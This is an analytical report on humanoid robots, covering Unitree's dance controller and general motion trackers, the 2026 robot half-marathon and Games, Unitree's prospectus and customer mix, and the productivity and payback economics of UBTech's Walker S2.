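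Starting the dance safely was also difficult. Unitree's walking software gives up control of the motors only when they are limp, so each takeover left the robot without power for about a tenth of a second. In one early design the robot collapsed, and in another it lurched a metre forward. The final design holds the robot stiffly in whatever pose it has sagged into and fades in the new controller over three seconds. It worked in all its recorded takeovers, but fewer than ten were recorded across all the designs.

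Soft floors remain a problem. Later versions consistently fell on foam because the simulated floor had always been rigid. On foam, the foot sinks and tilts, and the floor pushes back differently than it did in training. More training on a rigid floor wouldn't have revealed this weakness. Varying the floor's softness in training might help, but Shehata hasn't tried it.

### A controller that knows one movement

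Shehata's controller can only perform this dance. Training builds the movement into the network, and a counter tracks how far through the dance the robot is. If the choreographer wants one arm lower, Shehata has to edit the reference and train the network again. The same is true of the ten-minute version, which is long because it repeats.

A general tracker receives the desired movement as an input while it runs, so one network can follow many different movements. Unitree says it fine-tuned general-purpose controllers for the gala, which suggests its method was closer to this than to Shehata's.

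*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) describes a general tracker for the G1, trained on 11,151 human movements, including walking, dancing, stretching and handling objects. Training took about 25 hours on one graphics card. In simulation, the tracker completed 1,024 movements it had not practised without a fall, as did every variant it was compared with. This result puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, for movements of this kind on a flat floor with no disturbances.

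Staying upright is easier than moving accurately. On average, the robot's limbs were about 4 cm out of place relative to its body, and its body was about 20 cm from its intended position on the floor. Errors of that size are fine for a gesture but far too large for picking up a small part.

The same network then ran on a real G1 without further training. The robot kept its balance while the researchers pushed and dragged it. It could also squat on a soft mattress, although it had never been trained on one. This is consistent with the falls on foam, because the squat kept both feet down, while Awa Odori repeatedly puts the robot on one leg. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman think stable walking on such a surface would need dedicated training.

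Longer dances on real hardware have gone less well. In *Switch-JustDance*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier general trackers by having a G1 play the console game Just Dance, which awards points for copying an on-screen dancer. Songs last more than three minutes. The robot finished between 33% and 80% of its attempts without falling or overheating, depending on the tracker and how much the researchers had smoothed the movements. These rates are slightly inflated because the safety gantry sometimes helped the robot regain its balance. The best tracker averaged 2,900 points, while human volunteers averaged 8,538.

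Oddly, some of the trackers matched the dancer's poses more closely than the volunteers did. The game's score also seems to depend on rhythm and acceleration, so accurate poses that are slightly mistimed may not score well. Newer trackers would probably do better, but the experiment suggests that trackers shouldn't be judged by simulated falls alone.

### When the obstacle changes

A general tracker still needs a reference movement to follow. In *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when that movement no longer suits the surroundings. They gave simulated G1s a fixed reference for climbing onto a 50 cm box, then changed the box's height. They did the same with a hurdle and a staircase, using 500 robots for each test.

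| Obstacle | Success with a fixed movement | Success with a newly generated movement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm box (as in the reference) | 99.8% | 100% |
| 70 cm box | 60.6% | 96.6% |
| 80 cm box | 23.0% | 96.2% |
| 35 cm hurdle (as in the reference) | 98.8% | 100% |
| 55 cm hurdle | 34.8% | 92.0% |
| 20 cm steps (as in the reference) | 98.0% | 100% |
| 25 cm steps | 11.4% | 98.6% |

With five extra centimetres per step, the tracker went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing, even though it could sense the height of the ground around it and had been trained on varied terrain. It could make small corrections to the planned movement, but the changed steps required a different plan.

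In the better-performing system, a second network uses the terrain and the direction of the goal to generate the next half-second of movement for the tracker to follow. On a real G1, it produces a new plan every quarter of a second. The robot climbed a 75 cm box, crossed hurdles and stairs, and sometimes walked around a box that it was badly placed to climb.

The robot does more than replay a routine, since nobody scripts the individual movements and it adapts them to what its lidar detects. But the system treats its surroundings only as a surface to cross, so it can detect that a box is 75 cm high but doesn't take the contents into account.

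### Running without choreography

Races test motion control without a fixed sequence of movements. A running robot's controller is typically given a speed and direction, and generates the steps to match. Seo and colleagues took 15 minutes to train a controller of this kind to walk, using simulated rough ground and frequent pushes. Racing teams may well use other methods, but they also have to keep a robot upright on ground for which its steps were not planned in advance.

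On 19 April 2026, more than 100 teams took part in a half marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing. The 21 km course had slopes of up to 8%, 100 metres of climbing and 22 turns, according to the Belt and Road Portal (2026), a Chinese government website. Li Wenyao (2026), a reporter for the news site Huanqiu, adds that the robots had to cope with manhole covers and changes between hard and soft surfaces.

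A robot from the phone maker Honor won the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds without remote control, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). It averaged about seven metres per second and finished nearly seven minutes faster than the human record. The winner of the first race, in 2025, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

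Another Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person was controlling it. The rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Who is Winner?*, 2026), so its time counted as about 58 minutes.

About 40% of the robots navigated for themselves, and people steered the rest. In 2025, operators guided the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Li Wenyao reports that people were still allowed to intervene with the autonomous robots in four situations, and that a judge in a golf cart followed each robot to record battery swaps and rule violations.

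Reliability is harder to judge than speed. In 2025 only six of the 21 robots finished, and many fell repeatedly, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*. In 2026 one robot fell flat at the start and another hit a barrier, the Associated Press reports. Neither its article nor the city government's account gives the number of finishers, which would be a better measure of the typical robot than the winning time. The time limit was 3 hours and 40 minutes, according to China Daily (2026), so a robot could have finished at a brisk walk.

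An Honor engineer told the Associated Press that the robot's structural reliability and liquid cooling could be useful in industry. That seems right, and it may be the most practical result of the race. Motors that can run for 50 minutes without overheating should also last longer under a heavy load. The gala routine could hardly have tested this because it lasted only a few minutes.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

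Four months later, 666 teams brought 2,056 robots to the second World Humanoid Robot Games, a five-day event in Beijing. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) compares the best results with those of the first Games a year earlier.

| Event | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s |
| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s |
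| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m |

The 100 metres winner, Tiangong Ultra, was almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, although robots and people compete under different rules. The model that won the half marathon also ran 100 metres in 8.94 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026), so one model can evidently both sprint and run long distances.

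Remote control was also becoming less common. A referee told Zhang, Tao and Sun that more robots were competing autonomously than in 2025, particularly in the running events. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) says "many events" ran without remote control, which is less precise than the 40% figure for the half marathon.

The relay went much less well than the individual races. Only one team completed the 4 × 100 metres, in 4 minutes and 11 seconds. Four separate runs at Tiangong's best speed would take about 35 seconds. A member of the winning team said that passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges, on a track just 2.1 metres wide where large robots could easily collide. The team probably lost some time to caution, and may have run slower robots. But the need to coordinate and pass a baton still kept most teams from finishing an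 event at which robots otherwise beat people.

The Games also included 21 events based on work in places such as homes, hotels, shops and factories, with tasks lasting up to 20 or 30 minutes. In the home event, robots had to tidy up, handle clothes, respond to a new instruction and then return to the interrupted task. Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail events, and its founder Wang He said its robots competed fully autonomously. These events are far more relevant to a prospective employer than the sprints. But a gold medal shows only that Galbot did better than its rivals, and a robot that often fails can still win if the others do worse.

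### Balance without objects

Motion tracking is good at teaching balance because a simulator can endlessly vary the things that might topple a robot, such as a slippery floor, a weak motor or a shove. A legged robot carrying crates needs to withstand all of these and also bear the load, which training can help with too. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained a version of their tracker with random forces pulling on the robot's hands. With a 4 kg weight hanging from the real robot's hand, the elbow sagged by 6.6 degrees, compared with 15.5 degrees for a tracker without this training. They tested each version only once, but the difference is large.

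This kind of training leaves out any object the robot might hold. Shehata's reward compares the robot's body with the reference body and penalises certain ways of moving, but it has no term for a held object. The robot wore dexterous hands, each weighing about half a kilogram. Their fingers stayed still for the whole dance, and the controller treated the hands only as extra weight on the wrists.

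The result can look misleading. In one demonstration by Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, a robot crouches with a 1.5 kg box between its hands and stands up, lifting it. They state that this is not autonomous manipulation, because the robot doesn't observe the box or adapt its movement to it. If the box had slipped, the robot would presumably have finished the motion without it.

A tracker has no inputs for finding a part or detecting that the part has jammed, and better balance doesn't add them. In Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026), Wang Xingxing says that Unitree's robots in car factories do only simple assembly and need retraining for each new task. Shehata's dancer also needs retraining for each new movement, but this takes about two hours on one graphics card and doesn't require the physical recordings that manipulation training depends on.

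## Who buys Unitree's humanoids and what they do

Many of Unitree's customers buy a humanoid because they want to train it, whereas in a car factory, retraining a robot for every new task is a burden. Research and education brought in 73.6% of the company's humanoid revenue from January to September 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* (2026). Shehata's dancing G1 is a fair example of this kind of use.

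Figures like this are public because Unitree applied in March 2026 to list its shares in Shanghai. It had to publish a prospectus and answered two rounds of questions from the stock exchange, according to Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026). Unitree wrote these documents itself, and neither the exchange nor the securities regulator vouches for them. But hiding a known weakness from investors can be very expensive, and Unitree is much more candid in its prospectus (2026) than in its videos.

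### Mostly laboratories and classrooms

| Use | Share of humanoid revenue, January to September 2025 | Estimate for all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and education | 73.6% | 639 million yuan |
| Commercial consumption | 17.4% | 151 million yuan |
| Industry | 9.0% | 78 million yuan |

The estimates apply the nine-month shares to Unitree's full-year humanoid revenue of 868 million yuan. The shares are probably less exact than they look, because distributors brought in 38% of Unitree's 2025 revenue, robot dogs included, and the company may not always know what the distributors' customers do with the robots.

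Reception duty and guided tours at companies make up 50 to 70% of the "industry" category, according to Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?* (2026). That leaves between 2.7% and 4.5% of humanoid revenue for factories and all other industrial work. If those customers paid the average price, they bought between 140 and 235 robots in 2025.

Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025, up from 412 in 2024 and five in 2023. The better-known figure of more than 5,500 is for shipments, and includes almost 300 robots that customers had not formally accepted by the end of the year. Neither figure includes wheeled humanoids.

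The average price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (Zheng, 2026) reports starting prices of 85,000 yuan for the G1 and 29,900 yuan for the smaller R1 Air, so the 2025 average is still about twice the G1's starting price. The cheapest versions walk, run and dance on built-in commands. Customers who want to install their own software need a different version, and the high average suggests that many chose one, although sales of the full-size H1 also raise the average.

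An order from a laboratory is weak evidence that a robot can do a job, because researchers may buy a G1 to find out how to teach humanoids something they can't yet do. Researchers can also tolerate falls, which delay them a little and may break a part, whereas a fall on an assembly line can stop everyone else's work. Tech Buzz China points out that Unitree's customers also do much of the expensive work themselves, including integration and training. This helps explain why Unitree's gross margin on humanoids was 63% in 2025.

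Two anonymous Asian customers were among Unitree's five largest in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each spent more than eight times as much in 2025 as in 2023. Repeat orders on this scale are good evidence that Unitree's products are worth buying, but they don't show what the products are good for, because the totals include robot dogs and the two customers may be distributors.

Unitree's list of industrial customers includes State Grid, Sinopec, BASF and Amazon, but some of them may have bought robot dogs rather than humanoids. The company has sold robots for inspecting power equipment and for firefighting, which its prospectus describes mainly as uses for four-legged machines. A robot dog can inspect transformers by carrying a camera past them, which doesn't require hands.

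### What Unitree tells investors about its limits

Unitree says in its prospectus that its robots' hands are not yet precise or durable enough, and that its AI models do not generalise well to objects and situations that were not in their training. It lists both among the main technical obstacles to large-scale commercial use, and describes fine manipulation, decision-making and work in non-standard settings as immature.

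The specifications of Unitree's hands show part of the problem. Its simple gripper can hold up to 20 kg. The three-fingered hand has seven joints and 33 touch sensors but can hold only about 500 g. A five-fingered hand with 20 joints can hold 4.5 kg, but it weighs a kilogram itself, which the arm has to carry all day. Its fingertips return to the same position to within a millimetre, not counting any error from the arm or camera. For many factory jobs, the gripper is probably the best of the three.

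Unitree started late on generalisation. It spent its early research money on bodies and motion control, and began to strengthen its work on the "brain" in 2024. By the end of 2025 it had not collected real-world data or trained robots in factories on a large scale. The company says it was not yet clear which technical approach was best or which data was most useful. That is a reasonable explanation, since it was making money from other things.

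In January 2026 Unitree released UnifoLM-VLA-0, a vision-language-action model that performed 12 manipulation tasks on a real robot with a single network. This is progress on the retraining problem, since the robot doesn't need a separate network for each task. To generalise, the model would also have to perform tasks it wasn't trained on.

Unitree plans to put 2.02 billion yuan from its share sale into AI models, about 14 times its entire research spending in 2025. That money can buy some of the missing training data.

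Durability is harder to judge. Unitree tells investors that nobody has yet verified the battery life, computing speed and endurance of such robots on a large scale. Tech Buzz China contrasts the 95 to 99% uptime that factories require with the roughly 90 minutes that current humanoids manage, but these figures measure different things. A robot that works for 90 minutes and then gets a fresh battery in four minutes is available almost 96% of the time. To reach 99%, the battery change would have to take less than a minute. A factory can plan around short battery life, but a hand that wears out after a few weeks would be a much bigger problem.

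Even a humanoid that works well has to compete with people, conventional industrial robots and other automated equipment, which Unitree concedes offer better value in many industrial settings. These warnings in its prospectus are credible, even though companies tend to list every conceivable problem in the risk section, partly to protect themselves. The warnings fit the revenue figures, and Unitree makes them despite arguing elsewhere in the document that its gala skills will transfer to factories.

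Unitree has also built a wheeled humanoid for workshops, the G1-D. The company says the robot rarely falls over on flat ground, uses less energy and can adjust its height.

### The robot in Unitree's own factory

Three days before the gala, Unitree posted a video of a humanoid assembling parts at its factory in Hangzhou. The company called this "an actual deployment" of its AI model UnifoLM-X1-0. By November the video had 28 million views, according to Josef Chen's *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (2026).

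In the prospectus, Unitree says the same model completed a pilot in which it could assemble joint motors and do similar tasks autonomously. The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since a pilot does put a robot in a real workplace, but "deployment" suggests that the robot has taken over the job rather than being tried out on it. Unitree's summary of the pilot gives no success rate, cycle time or number of interventions.

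Unitree could easily have collected these numbers. It built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, which would have needed about 166,000 joint motors if they all had 29 joints like the G1. Supporting a failure rate of one in 2,000 would take 6,000 attempts without a failure, or about two weeks of that production. Few companies have a better place to test a humanoid, because its designers are in the same city and failures wouldn't affect an outside customer.

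People still do most of the work at the factory. Josef Chen, who toured it in November, saw one or two new automated lines in the building where the motors are made. Workers at old-fashioned winding machines filled the rest of the floor.

Unitree's spending on outsourced labour also rose from 19 million yuan in 2024 to 68 million in 2025. According to the prospectus, these workers mainly do repetitive, technically simple assembly and testing, along with support jobs such as storekeeping and cleaning. Humanoid companies usually name this kind of assembly as their robots' first factory job. Unitree can get humanoids at cost, yet it plans to reduce the outsourced work by building automated production lines.

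Unitree has an economic reason, as well as a technical one, for using few humanoids in its factory. Josef Chen reports that labour makes up only 8% of Unitree's cost of making robots, and most of the rest is parts. If humanoids did half of that labour for free, the total cost would fall by 4%. The new motor line should cut the labour in each motor by more than half, but Unitree expects it to make one robot model less than 2% cheaper. So humanoids may be able to do the work, but their scarcity in the factory suggests that Unitree, which has better information than any other customer, doesn't yet see them as the cheapest way to get it done.

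### The car factories

Unitree's trials with carmakers began in 2024 and have had similar results. The robots are slower than people even at simple assembly. Wang Xingxing says this and the retraining are why the company hasn't promoted them on a large scale, according to Gasgoo.

How much retraining matters depends on how long a task lasts. Suppose a robot needs two weeks of retraining for each new job. If it then does that job for a year, retraining takes up about 4% of its time. If it does the job for only a month, retraining takes up almost a third. The longer a task stays the same, the smaller the share of time spent retraining, but the more sense it makes to build a conventional machine for the task. A general-purpose robot ought to have the advantage when tasks change often, but that is also when Unitree's robots lose the most time to retraining.

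Gasgoo infers that if Unitree is struggling, manufacturers with less production-line experience are probably doing even worse. That may be true of many of them, but Unitree leads the world in humanoid sales, not necessarily in factory work, and says it has done little factory training. It also tells investors that some Chinese rivals focus more on industrial settings, although it regards their work as still experimental.

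### Where the rest of the market is

Companies worldwide shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. Gasgoo reports these figures with a breakdown by use. The shares work out to roughly the following numbers of robots.

| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
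| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |
| Everything else, including homes | 2.7% | 600 |

Almost twice as many robots went to entertainment as to manufacturing and logistics together. Still, 2,800 went to manufacturing in six months, more than half as many as Unitree sold for all purposes in 2025.

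The table counts shipments, so it doesn't show how many of the 2,800 are doing useful work. Some are probably in pilots, and others may be in storage by now, given Caixin's report that factories have removed many robots for poor performance. Chen Shiyi (2026), writing for the news site Huanqiu, cites analysts who think customers still place most orders to find out whether the robots work. The total is also uncertain, because Xinhua gives about 19,100 shipments for the same six months. At that level, manufacturing would have received about 2,400.

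Counterpoint's research share of 27% is far below Unitree's 73.6%, but the two are hard to compare because Unitree's figure is a share of revenue, and laboratories tend to buy the more expensive versions. Unitree's figure also covers an earlier period and only one company, whose programmable robots are especially popular with researchers. Factory work is a small share in both sources, and smaller at Unitree than elsewhere.

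"Data production" is the category most likely to affect the others. Its robots, like those at the school in Jinan, don't do useful work themselves, but good training data from them may eventually help factory robots do more.

### Performing as a business

Entertainment is paid work for humanoids, though people sometimes discount it. It suits them because a routine is short enough for one battery, the organiser can choose a flat floor, and nobody compares the robot's output with a person's. An audience may even enjoy a stumble that a factory would have to count as a failure. In December 2025, six G1s danced beside the singer Wang Leehom at a concert in Chengdu and did a series of forward flips, according to the prospectus.

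The cost of appearing at the gala gives some idea of what this publicity is worth. In the first quarter of 2026, Unitree's revenue rose by 68% to 423 million yuan, but its profit before one-off items fell by 53% to 40 million. The company attributes the fall to research and higher selling costs, including gala promotion. If its gross margin stayed at about 60%, as in 2025, its costs other than production and research must have risen by around 120 million yuan. That fits Caixin Global's report of an entry fee above 100 million yuan, although the increase also includes other expenses.

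At 2025 prices and margins, Unitree earns about 105,000 yuan on each humanoid before overheads. A fee of 100 million yuan would pay for itself if the show led to about 950 extra sales, or 18% of the previous year's total. That seems achievable for an advertisement on China's most-watched programme.

It is less clear whether that happened. Xinhua reports that Unitree's revenue for the first half of the year was about 1.15 billion yuan, slightly above the top of the company's forecast. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about 729 million yuan for the second, 39% more than a year earlier. Growth was slower in the months after the gala than in the quarter that included it. Growth might have slowed even more without the show, and the totals include robot dogs, but there is no sign of a leap like the one in 2025, when revenue more than quadrupled.

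Rentals are the least stable part of this market. Cheng reported a surge in holiday bookings after the gala. By May, Unitree was telling investors that excitement about the industry was gradually easing, and warning that weaker short-term demand, such as for rentals, could lead manufacturers to compete on price.

To see why a manufacturer would worry about this, suppose a rental company buys a basic G1 for 85,000 yuan. Not counting transport and an operator, it recovers the price after 17 bookings at 5,000 yuan each, but needs 85 bookings at 1,000 yuan. High fees while the robots are in fashion attract more rental companies, whose additional robots then push fees down.

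Sales of new robots can fall even if bookings don't. For example, if rental companies own 1,000 robots and bookings rise by half, they buy another 500. If bookings then stay at that level, the companies need new robots only to replace broken ones, so the manufacturer sells 500 fewer. Sales also suffer as the novelty wears off, because a dance is worth less to an organiser once everyone has seen it, whereas a robot that tightens screws doesn't depend on novelty.

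### What investors paid for

Unitree's shares began trading on 19 August 2026. The company had sold them at 150.80 yuan each, which valued it at about 61 billion yuan. Investors such as funds had applied for 2,760 times as many shares as it initially offered them, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*.

Unitree's shares first traded at 1,100 yuan. Within a week the price had fallen to 602.80 yuan, which valued the company at 244 billion yuan, Gasgoo reports. Unitree (2026), the official offering notice, puts the offering price at 103 times the company's 2025 profit before one-off items. At 602.80 yuan, the multiple was about 413.

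Selling G1s to universities can hardly justify such a price. Unitree aims to build 75,000 humanoids a year within five years, according to eWeek. If research and education kept their 2025 share, laboratories and schools would have to buy about 55,000 a year. Tech Buzz China expects that market to saturate long before then, and doubts that entertainment can support millions of robots. Investors must have been counting on factories, homes or other large markets that barely appear in the company's accounts.

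Gasgoo attributes the fall in the share price partly to a growing realisation that mass commercial use will take time. But Unitree's Wang Xingxing had told investors before the listing, in an online question-and-answer session on 7 August, that demand came mainly from research, education and commercial consumption, and that large-scale industrial use would take time. Chen Shiyi noticed that the prospectus Unitree filed in May had already moved slower growth to the top of its list of risks, replacing the difficulty of technical breakthroughs. The share price had also risen sevenfold in one morning, so it was likely to fall with or without new doubts about robots.

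### The gala as a guide to demand

Entertainment became the largest use of Unitree's humanoids in the first half of 2026. Gala viewers could have guessed that event organisers would buy robots like these, because the show was practically a product demonstration for that use. But the gala was also an advertisement and probably created some of the demand, so the evidence that it predicted the market is a little circular.

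The routine was also useful evidence for laboratories. A researcher training a new controller needs a robot that can survive many falls, responds quickly and has strong joints. Two dozen G1s doing flips on live television suggest that the hardware meets these needs. The robots didn't perceive their surroundings, but such a buyer doesn't mind, because the research project may be to add that ability.

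Guided tours fall somewhere in between. A robot that greets visitors and follows a fixed route must keep its place and avoid falling, as the performers did, but it must also cope with a child standing in its way. Judging by this work's share of Unitree's industrial revenue, Wang was right to expect early results from it.

The show was a poor guide to factory demand. Unitree had the most famous humanoids in China in both 2025 and 2026, but it earned less than 5% of its humanoid revenue from factories and other industrial work in the period for which it has given figures. Agility may even be a disadvantage in factories. After visiting Kepler, a humanoid maker in Shanghai, Tech Buzz China concluded that companies have to design robots for industrial reliability from the start, since factories need the same stable movement for hours. Unitree says in its prospectus that robots working long shifts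 on a single task need better battery life and cooling, while general-purpose robots have to be flexible and easy to program. It says it lacks the staff and money to develop a specialised machine for every use.

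## UBTech's Walker S2 and the cost of a slower worker

While Unitree sells mainly to laboratories, UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, designs humanoids for factories. Its Walker S2 walks on two legs, carries up to 15 kg and can reach from the floor to 1.8 metres, according to the company's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. Its waist turns 162 degrees each way, so it can move a box from a shelf in front of it to one almost directly behind without taking a step.

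UBTech has concentrated on three kinds of job. In handling, the robot takes bins off a stack, carries them and restacks them. In sorting, it picks car parts from racks or strips soft protective sleeves from bolts. In quality checks, it looks for missing parts in a kit, plugs in a charging connector to test it, or checks air conditioning for leaks. UBTech says it chose these jobs because they are repetitive and its customers have trouble keeping staff in them.

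The Walker S2 also changes its own battery in three minutes. UBTech says this lets it work around the clock, and it needs the extra hours because it is slow.

### A third to a half of a person's output

In January 2026 Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times that the Walker S2 reaches 30 to 50% of human productivity. That range applies only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control, Ngo (2026) reported in *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*. UBTech aims to reach 80% by 2027.

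A company has little reason to make its own product sound slow, so the robot is unlikely to be much faster than this. It could be slower, because the figure comes without a cycle time or a success rate. Tam probably meant output per hour, but if the comparison was per day, the robot could be much slower. A robot that needed 20 hours to produce 40% of what a person does in eight would work at only 16% of a person's pace.

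People also have to swap the Walker's hands when it changes tasks, such as from stacking boxes to checking parts. The simplest solution is to leave it on one job, but then it competes with conventional machines built for that job. Tam said UBTech hoped to develop a multifunctional hand during 2026. In August the company still listed five-fingered hands among the technologies it planned to work on.

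UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives a success rate but doesn't update the productivity figure. In the laboratory, robots using wrist cameras and a vision-language-action model succeeded in 75% of attempts to load and unload parts. If it could retry safely, a robot would succeed within three tries about 98% of the time, but it would need about a third more attempts on average, which would slow it down further. This test used a newer method on a fiddly task, so the Walker may well be more reliable at stacking boxes.

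On 29 November UBTech unveiled a successor, the Walker S3, which can work for up to eight hours on one charge, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). The longer battery life is convenient but saves little time, because the S2 could already change its battery in three minutes. The S3 also has five to six times the computing power of the S2, which could matter more if it helps the robot work faster or make fewer mistakes.

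### When a slow robot pays for itself

A buyer can estimate the payback time by dividing the robot's price by what it saves each year:

payback time = price ÷ (yearly labour savings − yearly upkeep)

The labour savings depend on the robot's pace and how long it runs each day. A robot that works at 40% of a person's pace for 20 hours a day does eight hours of human work (0.4 × 20), or one full shift. In a factory open only eight hours a day, the same robot replaces 0.4 of a worker.

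Someone also has to clear jams, change hands and restart robots that have stopped. If one person looks after k robots, every hour a robot runs costs 1/k hours of that person's time. With r for the robot's relative pace and h for its daily hours, the net saving is:

workers saved = (h ÷ 8) × (r − 1/k)

With ten robots per supervisor, the robot that replaced one worker saves only three quarters of a worker once the supervisor's labor is counted. With five robots per supervisor it saves half a worker, and with two and a half it saves nothing. The actual saving is probably somewhat smaller, since a technician who can fix robots costs more than a person who stacks boxes.

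UBTech's half-year accounts show that it sold 921 full-size humanoids for 590.3 million yuan, or about 641,000 yuan each. The table uses this average as the price, but it includes services and covers all full-size models, so a Walker S2 may cost more or less. Wages differ a lot between cities and jobs, so the table uses two possible annual costs of employing a worker. It assumes a 20-hour day and annual upkeep of 5% of the price, or about 32,000 yuan.

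| Robot's pace | Robots per supervisor | Workers saved | Payback if a worker costs 100,000 yuan | Payback if a worker costs 150,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No supervision | 1.0 | 9 years | 5 years |
| 40% | 10 | 0.75 | 15 years | 8 years |
| 40% | 5 | 0.5 | 36 years | 15 years |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0 | Never | Never |
| 80% | 10 | 1.75 | 4.5 years | 3 years |

Fifteen years is far too long for a machine whose maker replaced it with a better model after little more than a year. But the table is based on a robot that works the same days as a person. If the factory also has work for it at weekends, the figure falls to about nine years.

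At a pace of 80%, the robot does twice as much work but needs no more supervision, so the net saving more than doubles. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thinks 80% may be sufficient because robots don't take breaks or holidays. That seems optimistic at today's price. For the robot to pay for itself in two years at the lower wage, its price would have to fall by half, to about 320,000 yuan. UBTech could get close to this without selling below production cost, since its overall gross margin is 44.7% and it says its full-size humanoids earn more than its other products.

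Robots may pay off much sooner in some jobs. Aitu, a sewing technology company in Zhejiang province, makes a robot that separates pieces of fabric and estimates that it could pay for itself in about 18 months, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Aitu also reports a 97% success rate, but only for one type of fabric and product.

### Why companies order early

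Tam attributes the early orders to fear of falling behind, arguing that a competitor such as BYD may be left behind if Tesla gains an advantage by putting its own humanoids on its production lines. Tam benefits from this fear, but it is a plausible motive. Ten robots at the average price cost 6.4 million yuan, a small sum for a large carmaker that wants to find out whether they work.

Staff shortages are another reason. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, says garment factories can't recruit enough people or persuade them to stay. If a workstation would otherwise be empty, the robot prevents lost production, which can be worth much more than a wage. The payback time is then shorter than in the table.

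Buyers also hope that experience will make the robots better. Tam describes a circle in which more robots at work produce more data, which improves the robots. But a company that waits may get the improved robots without paying for the earlier ones. It may also pay less, since UBTech's average revenue per full-size humanoid was 19% higher in 2025, at about 760,000 yuan, than in the first half of 2026.

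Buying robots can also help a company sell its own products. The American chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought Walker S2s for its plants, and UBTech uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute on China, suggests that the two companies may become each other's suppliers.

Some analysts doubt that the orders mean the robots are ready for work. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis says many deployments are still experiments and face "a lot of challenges" before commercial operation. Analysts at Haitong International think the main obstacle has shifted from hardware to the robots' limited ability to understand their surroundings, make decisions and cope with new situations, the newspaper Economic Information Daily reported in June.

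### Who is in the order book

By November 2025, UBTech had taken more than 800 million yuan in orders for its Walker robots that year (UBTECH, 2025). The company's press release lists BYD, Geely, Audi FAW, Foxconn and the delivery company SF Express among its partners, but does not give the number of robots each had ordered. It gives the value of only two orders. One, for 250 million yuan, was from an unnamed buyer. The other, for 159 million yuan, or about a fifth of the total, was for a centre in Zigong, Sichuan province, that collects training data.

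UBTech's accounts don't show how much of the rest came from factories. In the first half of 2026, 96% of its revenue from full-size humanoids fell into a category for customers outside education and logistics. That category can include both car plants and data-collection centres.

Data-collection centres resemble the robot school in Jinan. More than 70 were open at the end of June and 46 more were planned or under construction, according to a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Local governments support many of them, partly to attract robot companies. In the port city of Fangchenggang, for example, a city investment company set up a centre with UBTech, which helps to run it.

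A robot's slowness matters much less to these buyers because their product is the recording, often made while a person steers the robot. CAICT estimates that an hour of usable data from teleoperated robots costs about 275 yuan in a large operation and up to several thousand in a small one. An order from such a centre, like a laboratory's order for a G1, is therefore a real sale but not evidence that the robot can replace a worker.

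This market could become very large. CAICT cites an estimate that robotics might need a year of data from about 21,200 robots to achieve a breakthrough like ChatGPT's. That is 23 times the number of full-size humanoids UBTech sold in the first half of 2026. But people can also record their own movements with head-mounted cameras or hand-held grippers, which cost tens of thousands of yuan per set. CAICT adds that many centres duplicate one another's tasks and have yet to find a lasting business model. If the centres stop buying robots before factories start buying them in large numbers, UBTech will have to replace those sales.

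Orders from well-known manufacturers may be small trials. Airbus agreed in 2026 to buy Walker S2s for aircraft assembly, but says the project is in an "early concept testing phase". MERICS finds that UBTech's partnerships with big technology companies have so far been limited to pilots and tests.

Some of UBTech's other large numbers have little to do with factories. Its overseas orders of more than 50 million yuan include a reception robot and a lifelike companion robot (Gasgoo, *UBTECH Steps Up Overseas Push*, 2026). In October, UBTech and C&D, a supply-chain and property group, announced a joint venture that aims to sell 10,000 humanoids by 2030 (Global Times, *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots*, 2026), but no customer is obliged to buy them.

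### From an order to a working robot

After a factory orders a Walker, the robot needs more work before it can do a job there. UBTech says its staff first assess the job and design a solution, and a person then steers the robot through the task to check that it is feasible. After that, they collect data and train a model. The robot must then keep up for whole shifts, with few enough interventions to be worth having. A company can announce an order, ship the robot and record the sale before the robot meets that standard.

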